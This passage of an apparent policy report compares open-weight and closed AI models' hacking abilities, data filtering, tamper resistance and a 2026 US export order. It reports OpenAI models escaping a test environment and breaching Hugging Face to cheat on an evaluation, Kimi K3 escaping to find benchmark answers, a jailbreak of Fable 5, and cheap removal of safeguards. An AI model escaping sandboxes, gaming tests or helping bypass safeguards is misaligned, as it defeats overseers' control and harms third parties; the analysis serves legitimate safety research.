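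V4-Pro's low price matters most for work it can already do. On the tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost about 2% as much as Opus 4.5. One Opus run on the range costs as much as 71 V4-Pro runs, but the extra runs don't help if V4-Pro stalls at the same place every time. These figures use the developers' advertised prices. UK AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed.

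The range is easier to attack than a well-defended company because it has no security staff or defensive software, and models aren't penalised for setting off alarms. This makes all the models look more dangerous than they would be in practice, but it doesn't obviously distort the lag between open and closed models, because both faced the same network.

Another reason the estimated lag is probably slightly too long is that UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. Refusals hardly affected the results. The tests covered only cyberattacks, so the lag could be quite different in biology, where some people think attackers have a lasting advantage.

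### The follow-up on Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot AI published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. The best closed models completed the attack in six or seven runs out of ten. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended business network without human help if given initial access.

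Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April, was the first model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated attacks. GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In July, an open-weight model could occasionally complete one too, though no model had done so before April.

K3 was weaker at building exploits. The institutes used ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web code. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

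Tests by the private firm Irregular also showed both progress and limits. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks, but K3 solved none of the challenges in the firm's hardest set.

The government tested the closed models without the safeguards in their public versions. The tests therefore compare the models' capabilities, and a criminal using a public version of a closed model may get much less help than its score suggests.

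### Preparation time and Toner's "adaptation buffers"

UK AISI measures the lag because it gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses using the best closed models. How much defenders benefit depends on who has access to those models and how they use them.

Toner's argument for using this "adaptation buffer" is based on costs. The best model at any moment costs more to train each year, so a government that cares about the frontier can watch the few companies able to afford it. But any fixed capability soon gets cheaper to reproduce, so to keep a particular hacking skill away from criminals forever, a government would have to control more and more computers, eventually including gaming chips in people's homes.

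Toner suggests that governments use the delay to train the operators of power grids and water systems, help companies build defensive tools with the best models, and plan how to recover from a major attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, because controlling its spread becomes harder as more developers appear.

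Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases, and researchers can get better at predicting dangerous capabilities so that defenders can start work before the first closed model has them.

In August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, for two weeks and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks adds about an eighth to a four-month lag. That is enough to fix some flaws the partners find, but far too little to change how a hospital or power company manages its computers.

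Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already released better at hacking. In that case, a lag measured on release day would overstate the time defenders have. Toner's argument also covers only misuse by people, and Toner doesn't expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control.

### What defenders could finish in four months or seven

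In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber skills that UK AISI had seen. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on a cyberattack version of its capability index. Open models would have these skills in August if they trailed by four months, or in November if they trailed by seven.

The Firefox browser is one example of how much work this can involve. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that the company used an early version of Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in a single release in April. *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total that month, compared with about 20 in a typical month the year before.

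Suppose another software company discovers 423 flaws at the start of the period, and its customers take two months to install updates. It has to finish the fixes two months before attackers get the new skills, so it needs to complete

423 ÷ (lag in months − 2)

fixes a month. That is about 212 a month with a four-month lag and 85 with a seven-month lag. At Mozilla's old pace of 20 a month, the work would take 21 months. The company therefore has to work more than ten times as fast in one case and about four times as fast in the other. If its customers needed four months to install updates, no pace would be fast enough for the shorter lag.

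The company could reduce the danger sooner by fixing the worst flaws first. Buntz notes that only three of the 271 bugs Mythos Preview found received their own entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, and that most of the rest were less serious.

UK AISI warned in July that its results couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the April jump. In August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic then ran the model on ExploitBench, where it built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. For this kind of work, defenders had less than five months before an open model came close to Mythos Preview.

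They seem to have had longer for complete attacks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

Overall estimates disagree about whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with April's models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, put it about four months behind, which would make it roughly level with them. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months would put it at about the level of January or February, before the jump. Even the longer estimate offers defenders little reassurance, because seven months from April had passed by the end of November.

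### GLM-5.3 and unshipped Firefox fixes

A faster repair programme can also create a risk. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can read a security fix before users receive it. In October, Ament, Edelman and Barry tested whether GLM-5.3 could use these fixes to attack the current version of the browser (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026).

It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. A user only had to visit a malicious page for the attacker to read files on their computer. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per version, and the fastest attempt took 12. No provider's safeguards stopped them.

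The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on computing for the Firefox research, including early experiments and building a realistic test environment. A criminal would have to repeat some of that work before the first attack, but could spread the cost over many attacks. The researchers spent about the same amount on Chrome and failed to compromise it, though they don't rule out success with better prompts or a stronger open model.

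Closed models could already do similar work. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of 18 recent Firefox security fixes. But Anthropic controlled who could use it, while anyone could download GLM-5.3.

Months of preparation help only partly with this problem, because every new fix can reveal another flaw. The gap between publishing a fix and delivering it is the time that matters. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, then deliver them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly, but that is still several times longer than GLM-5.3 took.

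### Hugging Face's defence with an open model

Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, which runs the main download site for open models, found this when an AI system broke into its network in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials.

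Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading closed models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days, and they didn't have to send stolen credentials to another company.

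Hugging Face did not know at first which model was behind the attack. Five days after the disclosure, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that its own models were responsible. OpenAI said they had got out of a test environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face to look for information that would let them cheat on the test. Hugging Face's security team had already stopped the activity and was investigating it with open models by the time OpenAI contacted the company.

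The incident is good evidence that a defender can need a capable model that no outside company can block. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test one before an emergency. The incident is weaker evidence that the best models must be open, since GLM-5.2 was sufficient despite being months behind the frontier. Developers of closed models could also approve security teams in advance, but those teams would still have to send sensitive data outside their own network.

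Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but it said it was not presenting the case as an argument against safeguards on closed ones. In the attack, a closed developer lost control of its own system, which doesn't fit the usual picture of open models as the uncontrolled part of AI.

### Crimes with open and closed models

Criminals and spies have used both open-weight and closed models, and the best-documented early case involved a closed one. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* (2025) reports that the group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. Anthropic could trace the operation through its usage records and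 disrupt it.

But closed developers don't always notice misuse. A hacker in Ethiopia with little apparent skill used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that the two models flagged only ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren thinks the same person could now do this with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs locally.

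The clearest case of an attacker relying mainly on an open model was less successful. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a Chinese hacker using DeepSeek to choose targets and attack them automatically. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) reports that all the automated attacks failed. The hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand and got into three.

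Other attackers combined closed and open-weight models. In June 2026, researchers at Hunt.io found a campaign that used Claude Code and DeepSeek V4-Pro against governments and financial firms. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attackers stole employee data from a Thai government system and breached an Afghan one.

El Balad (2026), an Arabic-language news site, describes a hacker who used DeepSeek, Kimi and an older version of Claude. The hacker targeted up to 100 organisations in September, reached at least 30 websites and obtained data from more than 600,000 payment cards. The campaign cost about $8,000. It isn't clear how much of either campaign would have been possible with only one kind of model.

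TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, has found wider use of open models by hackers linked to the Chinese state. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that these groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI. AI may not have caused the whole increase, and TeamT5 couldn't always identify the model. The firm's chief analyst says the hackers also want Western models but find their safeguards harder to get past. This suggests that safeguards on closed models deter some attackers, even though they failed in the Ethiopian case.

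These cases can't show which kind of model criminals use more. Anthropic can search its own records for abuse, while researchers often learn about privately run models only when an attacker makes a mistake. Unit 42 discovered the hacker in its case because an AI agent had left a server exposed. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported interest in GLM-5.2 among Russian-speaking hackers in June, but talk on criminal forums doesn't establish that anyone used the model in a crime.

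### How much risk the open models add

One more open release now seems to add little to the risk of ordinary hacking, because attackers already have older open models and some have got what they needed from closed ones. A cheaper model can still increase the number of attacks. DeepSeek's low running cost is part of its appeal to the hackers TeamT5 follows. The firm had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for them.

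Uren concludes from cases like the Ethiopian one that governments should focus on improving security, because they can't keep dangerous models away from criminals. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) gave a similar warning in June and urged organisations to prepare. But even if a capability will eventually spread, delaying it by a few months can be worthwhile, as the Firefox example shows.

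Guillaume Princen, an Anthropic executive, says open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Cybernews reports that Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation replied that all models have vulnerabilities and that people can fix the ones they can see. This is a reasonable answer for a business worried about the security of its own AI system, but it doesn't address the risk of a criminal downloading a model to attack someone else.

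GLM-5.3 probably added more risk than most open releases because it is good at building exploits. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, and its public models had safeguards against such work. In August, GLM-5.3 gave attackers who couldn't get past those controls an ability that had previously required scarce expertise. None of the crimes documented here involved GLM-5.3, so the evidence for this added risk still comes from tests.

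## Kimi K3.1 Pro and safeguards that are meant to survive release

Moonshot AI tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before it published the weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, then launched the model on its own service on 23 October 2026. On Moonshot's own hacking test, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material left in and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3.

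Most other safeguards don't survive release. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that a developer loses much of its control over use once the files spread. Users can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. K3's safeguards were weak even without tampering. NIST reports that they did not stop the model from attempting cyberattacks in the British and American tests. A developer that wants lasting protection therefore has to publish a model that lacks the dangerous ability and is slow to regain it.

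### How much hacking skill Moonshot removed

K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training in the later stages, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed this training steadily improved the model's hacking, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the skill to security content in the data for mid-training (a stage between the long first one and reinforcement learning) and to security tasks among the reinforcement learning problems. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

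The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
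| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The last column is inferred from the four scores, which all match fractions of 21 to the decimal place. A test with 42 tasks would also fit, but only if every model happened to solve an even number of them. If there are 21 tasks, K3.1 Pro solved two fewer after the removal, and two equally good models would often differ by that much through chance. The ten-task improvement over K3 is much too large to be chance.

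Most of the skill remained without the security material. Training with that material added 57.2 points to K3's score, and training without it added 47.7, or five-sixths as much. Harder tasks might show a wider gap between the two versions, because the stronger one scored close to the maximum on this test.

Moonshot's stated aim was the modest one of not letting open weights "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it said K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders check old code that rarely gets a security review. But if closed models set the limit, each stronger one raises the level of hacking skill that Moonshot would be willing to publish. Closed models also come with safeguards and monitoring, so an attacker may get more help from a weaker open model.

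A better reason for the removal comes from comparing K3.1 Pro with V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek's open-weight model. K3.1 Pro would otherwise have been the best of these open models at building exploits. The removal put it just behind V4.1-Flash, which attackers could get elsewhere, so releasing K3.1 Pro added less risk. However, the gap between the two models was only one task both before and after the removal.

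### Filtering out knowledge before a model learns it

Filtering has a stronger record in biology. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from all of a model's training data. They worked with "proxy" knowledge, which is close to dangerous knowledge but fairly harmless itself.

The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 papers on the subject. About 92% of the documents had too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then judged the rest, so an ordinary biology article that mentioned pathogens could stay in. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

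O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the word search caught, more than 8% of the total. Filtering caused no measurable drop in scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. On biology questions that didn't let them compare the possible answers, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. This format mattered because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test.

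The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, had failed within several hundred steps of further training. Filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of relevant text. It also remained effective after training on unrelated Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid one of the suppression methods. Companies such as Airbnb adapt open models for ordinary purposes, so they would often accidentally remove a safeguard that harmless training can undo.

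In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) made filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. An article about farming can then stay in the training data without its one sentence on food poisoning. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities.

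Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering had more effect on the larger ones. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting compute about 30-fold. Token filtering lowered medical exam scores to near chance and slightly reduced knowledge of biology, but left knowledge of other subjects intact.

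The same pattern appears in protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. On one test, predicting how mutations affect a protein, the filtered models improved with size only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Developers have already used this safeguard in two published biology models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, which they trained without large sets of viral data.

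### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Rathi and Radford's factor of 7,000 applies to a model that never sees the missing text. An attacker who has the text can train the model on it, and this turns out to be cheap. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest model's performance with at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which costs less than $80 in rented computing. The model's original training took about

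6 × 3 × 10⁹ × 315 × 10⁹ ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP,

so undoing the filter took at most 0.4% as much. They estimate that undoing the one in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text and the skill to use it.

The text for an attack may be harder to get than the computing power. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good text could cost tens of thousands of dollars. They used the biology part of a collection of data and tests that also covers chemistry and cybersecurity, on which another team spent more than $200,000. The biology part contains only fairly harmless proxy knowledge, and assembling truly dangerous material would take more expertise. This obstacle hardly exists for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases.

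When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some groups of viruses from the data, the model got worse mainly at those groups. What it had learned about other viruses did not make up for the gap. Controls on a small amount of especially dangerous data could therefore make a filter last longer without much harm to other research.

Larger models might also be harder to restore. In the protein experiments, restoring a model with 3 billion parameters took at least 30 times as much compute as restoring one with 150 million, which is 20 times smaller. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a trillion-parameter model would cost roughly $16,000 to $26,000. That would deter a casual attacker but not a government. The estimate is a guess, though, because it extrapolates to models 300 times larger than any in the experiments.

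The evidence on model size is also mixed. Larger protein models needed more data, relative to their original training, to regain the missing ability, while Rathi and Radford's larger text models needed less. Kimi K3 has 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and these experiments can't show how well a filter would last at that scale.

### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

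O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on scientific facts because they are precise and appear in a small share of documents. A model that has never read how a particular virus mutates can't easily work it out, but a tendency such as insulting people or going along with harmful requests needs no special knowledge. This would explain why other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to manipulate.

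Hacking requires some factual knowledge, such as how well-known attacks work, but also the ability to read unfamiliar code, guess where it might fail and test the guess. A model learns that ability from ordinary programming, which nobody can filter out of the training data without ruining the model for its main commercial use. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering out medicine did slight damage to the related field of biology. Hacking overlaps with programming much more than medicine does with biology, so filtering it out would probably do more damage.

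Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this explanation. It completed about ten more tasks than K3, even though its training no longer included the security material Moonshot had identified. Unless the company missed a lot of that material, general coding practice taught the model most of what it needed to build exploits.

The comparison is not a clean test, though, because K3.1 Pro started from K3 and Moonshot removed security material only from the later stages of training. The model kept whatever K3 had learned in its long first stage. *Deep Ignorance* filtered the data from the beginning, and a Kimi model trained that way might be worse at hacking.

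A fair experiment would involve training two coding models from scratch, one of them without any text about security. Models small enough to train twice for research, though, are probably too weak at hacking to show a difference. A developer could run the experiment with a large model, but it would have to pay for a second full training run.

Filtering may also protect less in biology than the test scores suggest. O'Brien and colleagues measured factual knowledge, mainly with multiple-choice questions. Someone trying to make a weapon would also need to plan experiments and work out why they failed, and how well a model can help with that depends more on its general ability than on the facts it knows. A filtered model could lack key facts and still give useful laboratory advice to someone who had them.

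### What a model can read for itself

A model doesn't need to remember a fact it can look up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on abstracts of scientific papers and tested models on each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

They point out that a person with the same search tool could read the document directly, so the model would add little. This is true of a single abstract written in plain terms, but it is less reassuring when a large model can read many papers and explain them to a beginner. K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens at once, enough for several long books.

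Agents can also search for information without being told to. In August, according to Constantin, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and found a benchmark's answers online. In Moonshot's hacking test, the model already had much of the relevant information because it was given the source code and a hint. Attackers can also read the source code of open-source software, so removing facts about past flaws from a model's memory is less useful.

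Circuit breaking can help stop a model from using dangerous information in documents it is given. The developer trains the finished model so that dangerous topics scramble its internal activity. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, models with circuit breaking couldn't make good use of the abstracts, and models also trained on filtered data resisted more kinds of attack. But no combination of these defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the documents.

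### Training a model to resist tampering

Some developers try to protect the weights themselves. In tamper-resistant training, they simulate an attacker's attempts to change the model and adjust the weights so that those attempts achieve less. O'Brien and colleagues decided against using TAR, a prominent version of this method, because it took a lot of compute and was unreliable. Earlier tests had found that it resisted retraining poorly and made the model's writing less fluent.

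O'Brien and colleagues tried a related method along with circuit breaking, which modestly improved resistance to some attacks. They also trained models on biology papers that Claude had rewritten to contain errors, hoping that false beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge would be to fill. The altered papers added no clear protection beyond filtering and often raised the models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that even false biology taught the models enough to guess better.

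Progress is hard to judge because researchers usually choose their own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests, applying nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. This makes a defence less likely to look good only because its inventors tested it against an easy attack. The tests still can't establish that a model is safe, because someone may find an attack that isn't among them.

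Even a successful defence may deter few people who know how to retrain a model. O'Brien and colleagues observe that anyone who can run 100 training steps can easily run several thousand more. Such a defence is more useful against people who download a model and try only the simplest methods.

### Testing what an attacker could make of a model

If determined users can undo the safeguards, a developer can still test before release how dangerous the altered model could be. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in 2025 and described it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Its researchers acted as a well-resourced attacker and trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and at hacking. For biology, they also gave the model a web browser, so the test included information it could look up.

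The altered gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open models, but did not advance the open frontier much. OpenAI considered these results when deciding to publish the weights.

This approach addresses the right question, because attackers will use the most dangerous version they can make. But the result depends on how hard the developer tries, and a developer who wants to release the model, as most do, has an incentive not to try too hard. The result can also go out of date if new techniques make the same weights more dangerous.

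Moonshot's 2026 comparison is close to a worst-case test. The version trained with the security material scored 90.5%, which roughly indicates how much capability an attacker could restore. By OpenAI's logic, Moonshot should have decided whether 90.5% was acceptable, since the 81% score holds only until someone retrains the model. A skilled attacker with better data might exceed 90.5%.

The House committees' report describes how refusals were cheaply removed from Zhipu's newest open model, but that was a weaker test. The weights were already public, and the result measures how readily the model complied with requests, not the most it could do. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 before its weights were released, which shows that outside testers can do their work before release if a developer gives them access. Some proposals in Washington would make such testing compulsory.

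### What researchers still can't do

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al.) lists 16 unsolved problems in training data, training algorithms, evaluation, deployment and monitoring after release. The evidence from *Deep Ignorance* and its successors is relevant to several of them.

Developers disclose too little about their filters for others to learn from their work. Several said in 2025 that they had removed harmful text, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none specified exactly what they had removed or how they had checked the result. Moonshot's before-and-after scores are an improvement on this, and Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison. But other developers can't learn from scores alone how Moonshot distinguished security material from ordinary code.

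That line is hard to draw in any field. A paper on how a virus spreads can help both a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack. O'Brien and colleagues avoided the problem by using an existing benchmark to define what they wanted to remove. They also deliberately removed more than necessary, which could have side effects that standard tests don't detect.

After release, developers rarely learn whether their safeguards worked. Moonshot has no record of attempts to misuse private copies of K3.1 Pro, so it must rely on laboratory tests when designing safeguards for the next version.

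### Staged release

A developer can also widen access to a model in steps and stop if it finds a serious problem. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four increasingly large versions between February and November. Developers now more often host a model first and publish the weights later. Moonshot waited 11 days with K3 and 12 with K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai waited about as long with GLM-5.3.

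Before the weights are published, the developer can still monitor users and withdraw the model. But on the day Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, it also announced a deadline for publishing the weights. In a stronger version of staged release, the developer would set conditions in advance, such as passing a worst-case test run by outsiders, and publish the weights only if the model met them.

The developer could also permanently withhold part of the model. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that confines dangerous knowledge to a small subset of the parameters during training. The developer can delete those parameters from the public version and offer the complete model to trusted users, such as security teams or vaccine researchers. This should work best for knowledge that is easy to separate. If hacking skill comes mostly from general programming, there may be no small subset of parameters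 to delete.

A longer delay would give defenders more time to prepare, but it would greatly reduce the appeal of an open developer's model. If Moonshot held back its weights for three months, OpenAI and Anthropic would release nearly two more models in that time, at the pace SemiAnalysis measured.

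## The June 2026 US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The developer of a closed model can withdraw it within a few hours. In June 2026, a US government order about foreign users led Anthropic to switch off its two best models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone. Moonshot AI can't withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro in this way because the model is open-weight.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

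A week earlier, the White House had issued an executive order that invited developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank, the order allowed 30 days for this review and ruled out compulsory licences. *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, calls the scheme "not-so 'voluntary'" because the government could back it with export controls.

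### From launch to shutdown in three days

Soon after the launch, the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

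At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which quotes the letter, Anthropic needed a licence before it could give Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by midnight it had disabled both models for everyone.

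The letter gave no reason for the restrictions, and the two sides later described the danger differently. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak (a method of bypassing safeguards) made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company had an interest in that result, but Amazon and the government both had the original report and could check the result themselves.

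The official who spoke to Axios also said that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. On this account, the order was meant to give the government time to prepare. That would be a better reason for a short shutdown than the jailbreak, but Lutnick didn't give it in his letter.

### The terms for switching the models back on

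The government eased the order in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the letter also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Access to Mythos 5 remained limited to approved partners.

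In between, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing. According to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Lutnick's final letter recorded a promise to work on "protocols and standards" for later releases.

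The order also affected OpenAI, which never received such a letter. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, at officials' request. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses these to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. BIS had previously used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

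The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this an odd basis for an order that covered every foreign national. The letter also cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology. But that law supports the order only if something has been exported, and a person who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer while the model stays on its server.

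The weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as an export because they are the technology itself. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A control on the weights could therefore cover Anthropic's foreign engineers, but not its customers, who never receive the weights. Even covering the engineers would depart from past practice. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, former White House official Chris McGuire recalls that the Biden administration generally exempted foreign nationals in the country from its controls on emerging technology, to avoid hurting American business.

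The government could instead argue that the model's answers are exports. The rules define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, whoever or whatever wrote it. Just Security, a law and policy site, describes tests by the Law Reform Institute in which public models produced information that would probably fall under arms export rules. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and named no dangerous category of answer. The government would also have to justify blocking harmless answers, and whether it could do so depends on how well Anthropic's filters work.

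The broadest theory is that access itself is a "release" of the technology. The best argument for it is that a foreign company could acquire some of Fable 5's abilities through distillation. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers do this.

Existing rules mostly suggest that remote access to a model is not an export. BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The treatment of ordinary software is also a close parallel to distillation. Someone with a finished program can laboriously reconstruct its source code, yet the deemed export rule covers the source code but not the program. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

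Rozenshtein considers the government's legal framework plausible on its face, but the case against treating access as an export looks stronger. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. A week later the Commerce Department lifted the controls, so the government no longer needed a quick answer.

In November 2026, BIS claimed more power over remote services by issuing a rule that requires licences for some remote access to advanced chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts this with the bureau's earlier advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules. The new rule could encourage BIS to defend a similar claim about models, but it applies to chips that a supplier has exported, and a model provider does not export a chip when its model answers a prompt.

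### The exemption for published weights

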